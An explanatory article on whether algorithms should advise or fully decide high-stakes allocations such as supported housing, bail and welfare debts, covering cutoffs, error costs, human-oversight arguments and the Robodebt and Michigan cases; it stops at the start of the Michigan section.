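# Decision support or automation in high-stakes allocation: when to keep people in charge, and how algorithmic advice goes wrong

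## Allocation decisions and how a person and an algorithm can share them

An allocation decision determines who receives a scarce good or service, or who bears a burden such as an investigation. Housing offices, transplant programmes, child protection agencies, courts and health insurers all make such decisions, and many now use an algorithm in the process. In decision support, the algorithm gives a score or recommendation and a person decides, while in full automation its output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Agencies can also choose an arrangement between the two. The choice matters because it determines who can catch an error and how late in the process they can do so.

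Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, describes these problems as involving goods that are scarce and that society controls or regulates. Examples include organs for transplant, places in elite public schools and services for homeless people. Most societies don't allow these goods to be sold to the highest bidder (Iran, which has a market in kidneys, is an exception), so an institution has to choose who gets them.

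The stakes of an allocation decision depend on how much harm a refusal can cause and how much of it can be undone, not on scarcity alone. A parks department with forty allotments and two hundred applicants has to turn people away, but being refused supported housing or a donor liver can cause more harm, and less of it can be undone. Canada's federal rules for automated decisions are partly based on this distinction. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four impact levels, from reversible and brief effects to irreversible and perpetual ones, and requires a person to make the final decision at the higher levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, but the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that assigns the level, still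 takes duration and reversibility into account.

The other factor is how little power the affected person has. A borrower refused by one bank can try another, but a person has no alternative when the state holds a monopoly over the decision, as the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out. A right of appeal helps less than it seems to, because the person has to ask for the review after the harm has happened, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) observes.

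### From past records to a cutoff

A hypothetical city has 100 places in supported housing (flats that come with a support worker) and 1,000 applicants. Its analysts start with people who applied in earlier years and did not get a place, because their records show how applicants fare without one. The analysts choose an event to predict, called the target variable, which in this case is an emergency hospital admission within a year. A program then fits weights to the recorded facts, such as nights in shelters, ambulance calls and jail bookings, so that its predictions match what happened to those earlier applicants as closely as possible. Applying the same weights to a new applicant's record gives a predicted chance of admission, say 41 per cent, which is the risk score.

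Agencies often put scores on a short scale. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes, under a pseudonym, an American county's system that turns administrative records into a score from 1 to 10. Los Angeles used a scale from 0 to 17 based on questionnaire answers, and *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes how those scores became an ordered queue for housing.

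A score leads to an allocation only when someone ranks the applicants by it and sets a cutoff. If there are 100 flats, the cutoff falls below the hundredth applicant. The scores of applicants 100 and 101 may differ by a fraction of a percentage point, but only applicant 100 gets a flat. The budget determines where the cutoff falls, so with 150 flats it would be lower, even though the applicants' needs would be the same.

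Whole-number scores also produce ties. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 60 score 10, 80 score 9, and 860 score lower. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, set out what a strict ranking implies in such a case. The 60 are certain of a place, and the 860 have no chance. If everyone who scored 9 has an equal chance, each person's chance is the number of places left divided by the number of people with that score, which is 40 divided by 80, or one half. If 20 of the 860 had scored 10 instead, the chance for people who scored 9 would have dropped to a quarter, though nothing about them had changed.

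The city could instead give each band a fixed share of the places, which Moon and Guha call weighted prioritization. Each person's chance is then the number of places for their band divided by the number of people in it. If half the places go to the 10s, 30 per cent to the 9s and the rest to everyone else, the chances are about 83 per cent, 37.5 per cent and just over 2 per cent respectively. A lottery among all applicants would give each a 10 per cent chance. Moon and Guha grant that lotteries are arguably a fairer procedure, but add that a lottery may be ethically or politically impossible when some applicants are in far greater need than others.

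A default is the result that stands if nobody acts. In Los Angeles, the housing allocation policy worked roughly as a default recommendation. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) lists the recommendation for each score: permanent supportive housing for 12 or more, either that or rapid re-housing (a lighter and shorter form of help) for 8 to 11, and rapid re-housing for 7 or less. There were too few places to meet the demand in each band, so the staff who matched people to housing could not have followed the policy exactly.

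### Fixed rule, prediction or language model

Algorithms can arrive at the number in very different ways. One is a fixed rule that people wrote down, for instance two points for a year on the street and one for a chronic illness. The Los Angeles scores came from such a rule, the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that more than a thousand North American communities have used. According to *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), applicants answer brief questions about housing history, health and social support, and a preset rubric adds up the answers. Anyone who has the rubric can redo the sum by hand or dispute a weight, since a person chose it.

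A statistical prediction takes its weights from past records. People still chose the event to predict and which records and years to use, but nobody decided that an ambulance call should count for more than a night in jail. Points can reflect a judgment about who ought to come first, while a predicted chance only estimates how likely an event is. An easily overlooked variant is trained on caseworkers' past decisions instead of applicants' outcomes, so it predicts what a caseworker would have decided, including any mistakes.

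A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can take the questionnaire answers as text and reply with a preference. Nobody wrote scoring weights for it, and usually nobody fitted it to the city's own outcomes. Asking it to rank the whole list at once gives unreliable orders, so Pokharel and colleagues present two households at a time and combine the wins into a score for each. Their design samples 40 per cent of the possible pairs, which for a thousand applicants would mean about 200,000 comparisons out of 499,500. A rubric or a fitted model returns the same number whenever it gets the same file, but a language model may not, because it usually draws its words at random from a range of likely ones.

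Legally, a system's role in a decision can matter more than the technique it uses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system, from hand-written rules to generative AI, that replaces or assists judgement in a decision about a client. It does not cover an age limit already fixed by regulations.

### The two kinds of mistake

Whatever produces the ranking, the city can house someone who would have managed without a place, or miss someone who would not. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants would end up in an emergency ward if they got nothing, and the top 100 names include 55 of them. Then 45 places go to people who would have managed, and 145 people who needed one miss out. Even a perfect ranking would miss 100, because there are only 100 places for 200 people. With a better algorithm, the city could house up to 45 more of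 the people who need a place, but it would need more housing to reach the other 100.

The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. Giving a flat to someone who would have managed without it wastes part of a budget, though the tenant is still better housed. A person the city misses may lose a limb or die. If the city could buy places as it needed them, it could set the cutoff by comparing how bad the two mistakes are. Let *F* be how bad it is to give someone an unneeded place, and *M* how bad it is to miss someone who needed one. Suppose also that a place reliably prevents the harm. (The people most in need are often not those a place would help most, and the calculation then changes.) Housing an applicant whose predicted chance of harm is *p* is worthwhile when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). The cutoff should therefore be 10 per cent if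 a miss is nine times as bad as an unneeded place, and 50 per cent if the two are equally bad.

When an agency allocates burdens instead of benefits, wrongly selecting someone tends to be the worse mistake. An agency that investigates an honest claimant for fraud may stop the payments that cover her rent, while an agency that overlooks a fraud loses some money. If the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, the same formula puts the cutoff at a 90 per cent probability of fraud. Someone has to choose that ratio, because statistics cannot determine it, and any cutoff an agency adopts implies one even if nobody discussed how bad each mistake would be.

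The city will also have trouble counting its mistakes afterwards, because it can't see how the people it housed would have fared without a place, or how the people it refused would have fared with one.

### Five ways to share the decision

There is no agreed number of ways to divide a decision between a person and an algorithm. The Canadian guide distinguishes full from partial automation, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, and an older engineering scale, reproduced in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), has ten. Five arrangements are enough to separate the cases that matter for allocation.

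| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can change the result | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | The caseworker | A supervisor or an appeal body | The caseworker and the agency |
| Person with an optional score | The caseworker, who may use the score or ignore it | A supervisor or an appeal body | The caseworker for the decision, the agency for the quality of the score |
| Default recommendation with overrides | The caseworker, though the ranking stands unless she departs from it | The caseworker, often with a written reason | The agency for the default, the caseworker for each override |
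| Automatic decision with review on appeal | Nobody case by case; the ranking takes effect | A reviewer, for applicants who appeal | The agency, and the reviewer for the appeals |
| Full automation | Nobody case by case; the ranking takes effect | Nobody inside the process; the agency can only change the system | The agency and the official who approved the system |

Under the first two arrangements, caseworkers choose the hundred applicants and may or may not have looked at a score. Under the third, the top hundred get places unless a caseworker overrides the recommendation, meaning departs from it. Because the number of places is fixed, an override always affects a second applicant. If a caseworker gives a flat to the applicant ranked 130th, the applicant ranked 100th loses one, usually without learning why.

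The fixed number of places also limits appeals. By the time a reviewer agrees that applicant 240 should have had a place, all hundred may have tenants. The city must either hold some places back, so that the first cutoff falls at, say, the ninety-fifth name, or offer successful appellants a position in next year's queue. Under the fourth arrangement, the decision is fully automated for any applicant who never appeals.

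*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a hospital model that wrongly classifies a patient as ineligible for emergency care. Under full automation, the system immediately denies the patient that care. If a nurse must first approve or override the model's output, she can catch the error before it affects the patient.

The last column of the table is the easiest for agencies to leave vague. Canada's 2023 directive assigns responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to someone else named by the head of the department. Without such a rule, blame can fall on whoever was most closely involved. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for an employee who stays in the process and is held liable for a system she could do little to correct.

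### When the label misleads

An arrangement's name is weak evidence of how it works. Suppose the city calls its system decision support, but each caseworker has five minutes per file and sees only the score. She signs every decision, but even if she is free of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it, she has no other information to check the score against. Meyer argues that a person needs independent information to contribute anything meaningful, and he asks whether a loan decision counts as human when the bank employee has no such information about the applicant. Read literally, laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions don't cover this kind of arrangement, because a person is nominally involved.

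Regulators in Canada and the European Union have therefore considered how a tool influences a decision as well as who signs it. On its page *Essential Services*, the European Commission treats a tool that flags benefit claims for investigation as high-risk even though a case handler judges every flagged claim, because the flag itself can lead to delay or suspension. The two authorities differ on tools that summarise information. The Canadian directive covers a system that condenses a client's information for the officer who decides on eligibility. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves, so the safeguard depends largely on whether the case handler actually opens them.

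The label can also overstate the algorithm's role. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores people who seek housing help, but each step after they are ranked by score also affects who is housed and when. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes these steps. Staff check eligibility for particular programmes and maintain the waiting lists. Housing providers ask for a referral when they have a vacancy, and somebody then has to find the client, who may be in hospital or in jail, or may turn the offer down.

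### The order of the choices

An agency does well to check the law first, because it may already settle who decides, regardless of accuracy. The agency can then consider whether to rank people at all, since it could use fixed shares or a lottery instead. If it does rank them, it has to say what the places are for, because a city that wants to reach the people in greatest need should predict different things from one that wants to do the most good with each flat. Frontline workers and applicants can still change that goal if the agency asks them before the analysts start work.

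A person and an algorithm have something definite to share only at that point. The agency can then pick one of the five arrangements, test it against the alternatives, set rules for overrides and reviews, and plan how to study the results once the system is running.

Meyer groups the choices under three questions (which decisions, by what process, and how to use the output), but they are not strictly in sequence, since plans for using the output are already part of the first. If the invented city knows that its caseworkers will have five minutes and no interview, it should consider that before it commissions a score, because the resulting system may be fully automated in practice.

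## Arguments for and against keeping a person in charge

An agency that leaves the final decision to a caseworker needs a reason to think she adds something. She might predict better than the algorithm in some cases, or she might do work other than prediction, such as weighing one aim against another or answering for the result. A better model could make her unnecessary if she is there because she predicts better, but not if she is there to answer for the result.

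### People against formulas

Psychologists have compared people with formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl contrasted "clinical" prediction, in which a professional judges the case, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines the recorded facts. Even very simple formulas often did better than professionals. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) opens by quoting Meehl's 1986 remark that he knew of no other dispute in social science where such varied studies agreed so consistently. But when William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000, formulas were only about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and in roughly half the studies neither side had a clear advantage.

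A person's main disadvantage is inconsistency. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, represents a model's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and past charges. A judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant facts that nobody recorded, such as an expression of remorse, and *ε* for noise, such as the judge's tiredness. A judge therefore predicts better than a model only if what she learns from *U* makes up for the noise and for any mistakes in how she weighs *X*.

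People can also be biased. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compares white and Black defendants in New York City, after allowing for differences in their average risk of misconduct before trial, and attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' decisions. Human review is also slow. New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, handles around two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them, so when staff read every file, nearly all the claimants who wait are people it will eventually pay.

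The formulas are still not very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools that American courts use before trial. Given one defendant who will go on to offend or miss court and one who won't, the tools rank the first as riskier between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### The bail study and what later work changed

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares the decisions of New York City judges with a model's predictions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases to make the same prediction.

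They faced the problem of selective labels, which is that an outcome is visible only under the decision actually taken. Court records show how released defendants behaved, but not what the jailed ones would have done. To get around this, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 10 that the model ranks as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, and the analyst can count how many in each group later caused trouble.

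In one simulation, decisions that followed the model's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduced that share by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here chiefly means failing to appear in court. No court had used the rule, so these were estimates of what it could achieve if it replaced judges' decisions.

However, a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may be pursuing an aim that the model's predictions don't cover, rather than misjudging the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues could check only the aims they could name. In their simulations, violent crime also fell, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

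*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out what a researcher must assume before calling a judge's decision a mistake. If a judge may care about every characteristic of a defendant for its own sake, any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect judgement of risk. Suppose instead that a defendant's race may affect the judge's preferences, while his record of missed court dates affects only her estimate of his risk. She then makes a mistake if, among defendants of the same race, she releases one group and jails another that could not have missed court as often as the first. By this test, at least 20 per cent of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes. The bail study needed stronger assumptions because it pooled the judges, and so had to treat them as having the same aims and the same private information.

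The case for replacing judges also became narrower. In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan found that the judges' mistakes were concentrated among defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. Automating only those decisions never did worse than the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20 per cent on a measure that combined missed court dates with time in detention. Automating all decisions could worsen that result by up to 25 per cent, depending on how the two harms were weighted.

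What a model could do alone also differs from what happens when a judge receives its score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the evidence comparing people with algorithms mixed, and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Agencies therefore learn more about decision support from trials of people using a score, such as one in Colorado child protection, than from simulations in which the model decides alone.

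### Facts the records lack

According to the argument from information, a person who meets the applicant learns relevant facts that the records lack, and using those facts improves the decision. That person should therefore decide, or at least be able to override the algorithm. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

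Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test of the first premise and applied it to 2,893 patients who came to an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide which of them to admit. An existing risk score uses nine recorded facts about each patient, so the researchers grouped patients for whom all nine were identical. No formula based on those facts can tell patients in the same group apart. If doctors still tended to admit the patients in a group who went on to have a serious complication, they must have been using other information, and on average they were. But most of the 669 groups had only a handful of patients, which made it hard to say which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion.

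To get larger groups, they relaxed the definition. Let *X* be the recorded facts, *Y* the outcome, and *F* the set of models a hospital could feasibly run. A group *S* is indistinguishable, up to a small tolerance *α*, if every model *f* in *F* satisfies

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*.

In words, none of those models' predictions rise and fall with the outcome by more than *α* within the group. When *F* was limited to short decision trees, more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics were sorted into just seven groups, and the doctors' judgement still helped predict the outcome. This is weaker evidence that doctors have private information than the test with identical records provides, because a doctor might only be noticing a pattern in the data that is too complicated for a short tree.

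*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that a person can add information to an algorithm's predictions even if they are the worse predictor overall. Suppose the city from the previous section has 100 applicants with only two kinds of file. Of the 50 with file A, 40 will be admitted to hospital, and of the 50 with file B, 10 will. An algorithm that predicts admission for A and not for B is right 80 times. A caseworker who ignores the files and goes by the interview flags 70 per cent of those who will be admitted and 30 per cent of those who won't, whichever file they have, so she is right 70 times. Yet among the people with file A, the 31 she flags have a 90 per cent chance of admission, and the 19 she doesn't flag have a 63 per cent chance. If the city had 31 flats and gave them to the people with file A whom she flagged, it would reach 28 people who need one. If it drew 31 names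 at random from file A, it would reach about 25.

This supports involving the caseworker, but it doesn't show that she should have the last word. If she could override the algorithm whenever she liked, she might make decisions less accurate overall. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who can override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of these did no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, so the second premise holds for only a minority of the judges. Their advantage came from using private information and reacting less to striking events.

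An agency could also give a person a smaller role than the power to override the model. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that human judgement improves predictions in cases that an analyst can identify beforehand. The agency could send those cases to a person, or record what she notices and add it to the model's inputs. But recording her observations would weaken the argument for having her decide.

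### Supervising a reliable system

Many agencies want a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Engineers who study pilots, drivers and plant operators have long doubted that people can do this job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that a designer often automates a decision because people make it badly, and then asks a person to judge whether the computer got it right. People also struggle to keep watching when little goes wrong, and they lose the skill they need to step in.

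The most awkward problem is complacency. As a system becomes more reliable, its supervisor checks it less, so a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and an alert caseworker catches 120, leaving 80 errors. Its replacement gets only 100 wrong, but she has come to trust it and catches just 10, leaving 90. A third version that gets 20 wrong leaves only 20 errors even if she catches none.

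On this reasoning, mostly reliable tools are the dangerous ones, and an algorithm should take over all or part of a high-stakes decision only if it is significantly better than a proficient person. A tool so plainly imperfect that nobody is tempted to trust it can still help if it draws on information a person can't process, such as patterns across thousands of past cases, but the person must still make the whole decision.

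Agencies can also divide cases between a model and staff, so that nobody's job is only to monitor the model. In 2018 the Accident Compensation Corporation planned to let a model accept simple claims immediately and to pass all other claims to staff. The model could not refuse anyone. A wrong acceptance would cost the scheme some money, but staff would still decide claims for complicated injuries.

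The argument applies to allocation decisions only if caseworkers and judges behave like pilots. Some evidence suggests that they don't always, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that American judges override risk scores at high rates. Unlike pilots, judges seldom learn that the system was wrong, and they often have their own views about the case. An agency should therefore measure the risk of complacency in its own staff. The standard of "better than a person" also needs care, because a model could meet it on average and still do worse than caseworkers for applicants with sparse records.

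### Aims the score leaves out

Most allocation decisions serve several aims. A score measures one of them at best, so somebody has to weigh the others. In sentencing, for example, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may consider deterrence and retribution as well as the risk of another offence. In the city's housing queue, an applicant with a 38 per cent chance of hospital admission might have two children at a nearby school, while the applicant just above her, at 41 per cent, has none.

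The council could do this weighing itself rather than leave it to caseworkers, by deciding how many points children count for and applying that to everyone. If caseworkers decide one file at a time, a family's chance of a flat depends on who handles its case. The argument for individual discretion is strongest where nobody could have listed the relevant considerations beforehand and the law allows the official to act on them. Some judges setting bail, for example, may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. If such a judge detains someone for refusing to admit guilt, she is pursuing an additional aim without the authority to do so.

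### Someone who answers for the decision

The argument from accountability is that someone must answer for a decision that can take away a person's home or liberty. An algorithm can't explain itself to a tribunal or lose its job, so a person must decide. This assumes that whoever answers for the decisions must also make each one. The official who approved the system could answer for it instead, provided that she knew how it worked and had the power to change or stop it. Without such an official, people may face a decision that nobody admits to having made, a familiar complaint about Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments.

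Naming a caseworker or judge as responsible for a decision doesn't guarantee a better one either. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges bear less of the blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation, which makes them less accountable for the orders they sign.

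Putting more pressure on decision-makers may not improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in defendants' misconduct. In laboratory work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in 2000, however, people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. The results may differ because of what people were held accountable for, since voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but rarely about detained defendants who would have behaved well if released.

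### Reasons, a hearing and condemnation

A person who loses a benefit can reasonably ask why, and ask someone to reconsider. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) write in *Against Predictive Optimization* that this requires an explanation of the result, access to the data about the person, details of the model, and a way to get errors corrected. In one of their examples, mistakes in criminal records have led to wrong scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool used in American courts, and defendants had no way to challenge them.

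An algorithm can meet part of this demand, sometimes better than a person can. A points rule shows exactly which answer lost an applicant her place, whereas a caseworker may give a reason that had little to do with the decision. But a hearing must also let the applicant raise something nobody thought to record, with someone who can change the result. That person could hear appeals instead of making the original decision, but Wang and colleagues argue that proper appeals would use up much of the money automation was supposed to save.

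Some decisions also convey a message. *Justice by Algorithm* treats condemnation as a valuable part of a criminal sentence, and argues that algorithms threaten it even when they only advise, and even if they come to match human abilities. The paper calls for "meaningful public control" over sentencing algorithms. Its argument assumes that a sentence is partly a message from the community to the offender, which someone who thinks sentences should only deter might deny. The argument has little bearing on a waiting list for flats, where a refusal shouldn't express blame.

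### Whether a prediction justifies the treatment

Wang and colleagues criticize a more general practice, predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a limit on predicted accident risk. In this example, neighbourhood and family wealth predict accidents, so a careful teenager from a poor area is refused a licence. She can't find out why and has no effective way to appeal.

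Their example suggests an argument that a prediction alone can't justify burdening someone, because the justification must refer to that person and a prediction reflects only how people with similar records behaved. But most of us accept age limits, which also treat people according to their group. A judge who jails a defendant because she expects him to flee is also making a prediction, so the argument, if it works, counts against jailing people on any prediction, including hers. It is weaker for benefits, since a high chance of dangerous bleeding seems an excellent reason to give someone a hospital bed. Wang and colleagues likewise hold that burdens need more justification than opportunities.

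The rest of their case is practical. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems, and checked each against seven objections:

- an accurate prediction doesn't reveal which action would help;
- the recorded target differs from what the agency cares about;
- the people in the training data differ from those the system will judge;
- social outcomes are hard to predict;
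- error rates differ between groups in ways that technical fixes can't remove;
- appeals use up the savings;
- people change their behaviour to improve their scores.

They report evidence for all 56 combinations, though much of it is partial or circumstantial. Some of the stronger evidence, on accuracy, comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found COMPAS no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also nearly matched its accuracy with a formula that used two facts instead of 137.

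The dispute with supporters of algorithms is largely about the first objection. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and co-authors compared some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem of that kind. In bail decisions, a model may correctly predict who will miss court, but the prediction doesn't show whether help with getting there would work better than jail.

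Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers must show why a system is acceptable before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they dropped that phrase and wrote that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". This makes the comparison with people harder to avoid, because human judgement also fails by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and they describe the usual complaints that it is noisy, costly and biased. The alternatives they propose are simpler models, clear categories, partial lotteries and reforms that make the good less scarce. None of these leaves the decision to a caseworker's discretion. All four researchers later joined Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a group of 35, in a paper on connecting prediction with choosing an intervention.

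### What a perfect prediction would settle

One way to sort the arguments is to suppose that the city had a model that was never wrong about the event it predicts.

| Argument | With perfect predictions | What the city would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People see facts the data lack | Fails, as far as the facts bear on the predicted event | Nobody to correct the prediction |
| People are inconsistent, biased and slow | Strongest, as a reason not to let people predict | A process that keeps them from altering the prediction |
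| Supervisors grow complacent | Fails, because the supervisor has no prediction errors to miss | No monitor for the prediction |
| Decisions serve several aims | Unaffected | People to set the weights, and discretion where nobody can list the aims |
| Someone must answer | Unaffected | An official with the power to change the system |
| People are owed reasons and a hearing | Unaffected | An explanation, and a reviewer who can change the result |
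| A prediction may not justify the treatment | Unaffected, and most serious for burdens | Another ground for the decision, such as something the person did |

Better models and data would answer only some of Wang and colleagues' objections, those about weak predictions and unrepresentative records. Even perfect predictions would be useless if they were of the wrong event, or if the city didn't know how to help the people they identified.

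No agency has a model like this, and none may ever have one for social outcomes, so the argument from information will keep some force. Its strength depends on the place and the staff, and an agency can measure it. Adding a signature to each file doesn't address the arguments that don't depend on accuracy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* warns that a nominal overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable. A city could meet most of the demands behind these arguments by setting its weights in public, naming an official who can suspend the ranking, and holding hearings with some flats kept in reserve, even if no caseworker ever altered a score.

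## When to automate a decision fully, and what has gone wrong

A decision that needs no judgement about the individual doesn't need a caseworker. If a city pays a heating grant to every resident over 75 and already holds everyone's date of birth, a program can issue the payments, and asking staff to read each file would only add delay and typing mistakes.

The grant suits full automation. Its criteria are settled, so any two officials who knew the facts would reach the same answer. The register holds the fact that the rule depends on, and it is up to date. A resident of 76 who gets nothing will soon notice, and the city can correct the mistake within a week by paying her. The program also gives people money and never takes it away. *Automated decision-making*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Hall & Wilcox, offers similar examples, in which someone clearly qualifies for a benefit,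 visa or payment.

An agency can easily overestimate how well these conditions are met. Unlike a date of birth, a person's income changes, and the amount for a particular fortnight may appear only on a payslip and not in any government register. If nobody answers the phone, the agency may also not learn of an error that is obvious to the person it harms.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

An agency can automate part of a decision by letting a program approve claims but never refuse them. New Zealand's accident insurer planned to handle simple claims this way. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 9,600 are valid. A program accepts the 8,000 that look simplest, including 40 invalid ones, and sends the other 2,000 to staff. The insurer makes 40 wrong payments, but only 1,640 people with valid claims have to wait for a person to read their file, instead of 9,600, and the same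 staff can spend five times as long on each file.

The design works for entitlements, where approving one applicant doesn't mean refusing another, but not for the hypothetical city's 100 flats or for donor livers, where it does.

If the insurer later discovers the 40 wrong payments and demands the money back, people will owe money they may have spent in good faith. The insurer should therefore decide at the start who will bear the loss from such mistakes. Staff may also come to see every file the program didn't clear as suspicious, and those files are likely to come disproportionately from people with irregular work or patchy records.

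An agency also has to decide what happens when someone doesn't reply to a letter. If silence automatically leads to a refusal or a debt, the agency is still automating decisions against people. Systems in Australia and Michigan worked this way.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays many benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's income figures, which come from employers, often cover much longer periods. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government used the tax figures to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

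Murphy (2021), a Federal Court judge, explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the system spread a person's income evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the online version launched in July 2016 used the averaged figure to fill any gaps when people gave incomplete information or didn't respond.

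Averaging fails for anyone whose pay varies. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings, which she reports correctly. Averaging spreads her 13,000 dollars for the year over all 26 fortnights, at 500 dollars each. Suppose also that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 (invented rates, simpler than the real ones). On an income of 500 dollars she would have been entitled to only 400 dollars, so the system calculates that she was overpaid 200 dollars a fortnight, or 2,600 dollars in total, when she actually owes nothing.

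The same averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If she had claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights when she was working, and reported 500 dollars a fortnight instead of 1,000, her false reports would have matched the average.

Murphy thought the problem should have been obvious, since many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work. Averaging also fails for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide, as an expert witness to the later Royal Commission explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). The method was also unlawful. The court declared that a debt was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

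The government claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars in such debts from about 433,000 people, and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) puts the number of people higher, at 526,000, with 794,000 false debts among them. Some people borrowed or drew on their pensions to pay, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*.

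In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging, and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes this finding from the Royal Commission. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many cases, but the government kept the scheme going. It ended only in November 2019, more than four years after it began, when a test case reached the Federal Court.

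Redress has taken even longer. The government agreed to pay about 112 million dollars in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants did not have at the time. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, of which up to 475 million is for compensation. People who repaid a false debt can take a fixed 1,750 dollars without giving evidence of their losses, or try to prove a larger loss. The settlement also covers some bereaved people, because many documented deaths are connected to the debts. The administrators expect to finish paying by the end of July 2028.

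The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years. In a case study, Clarke puts Robodebt's net cost at about 3 billion.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan automated the more serious judgement of whether a person claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. Its unemployment agency was short of money and in 2010 owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

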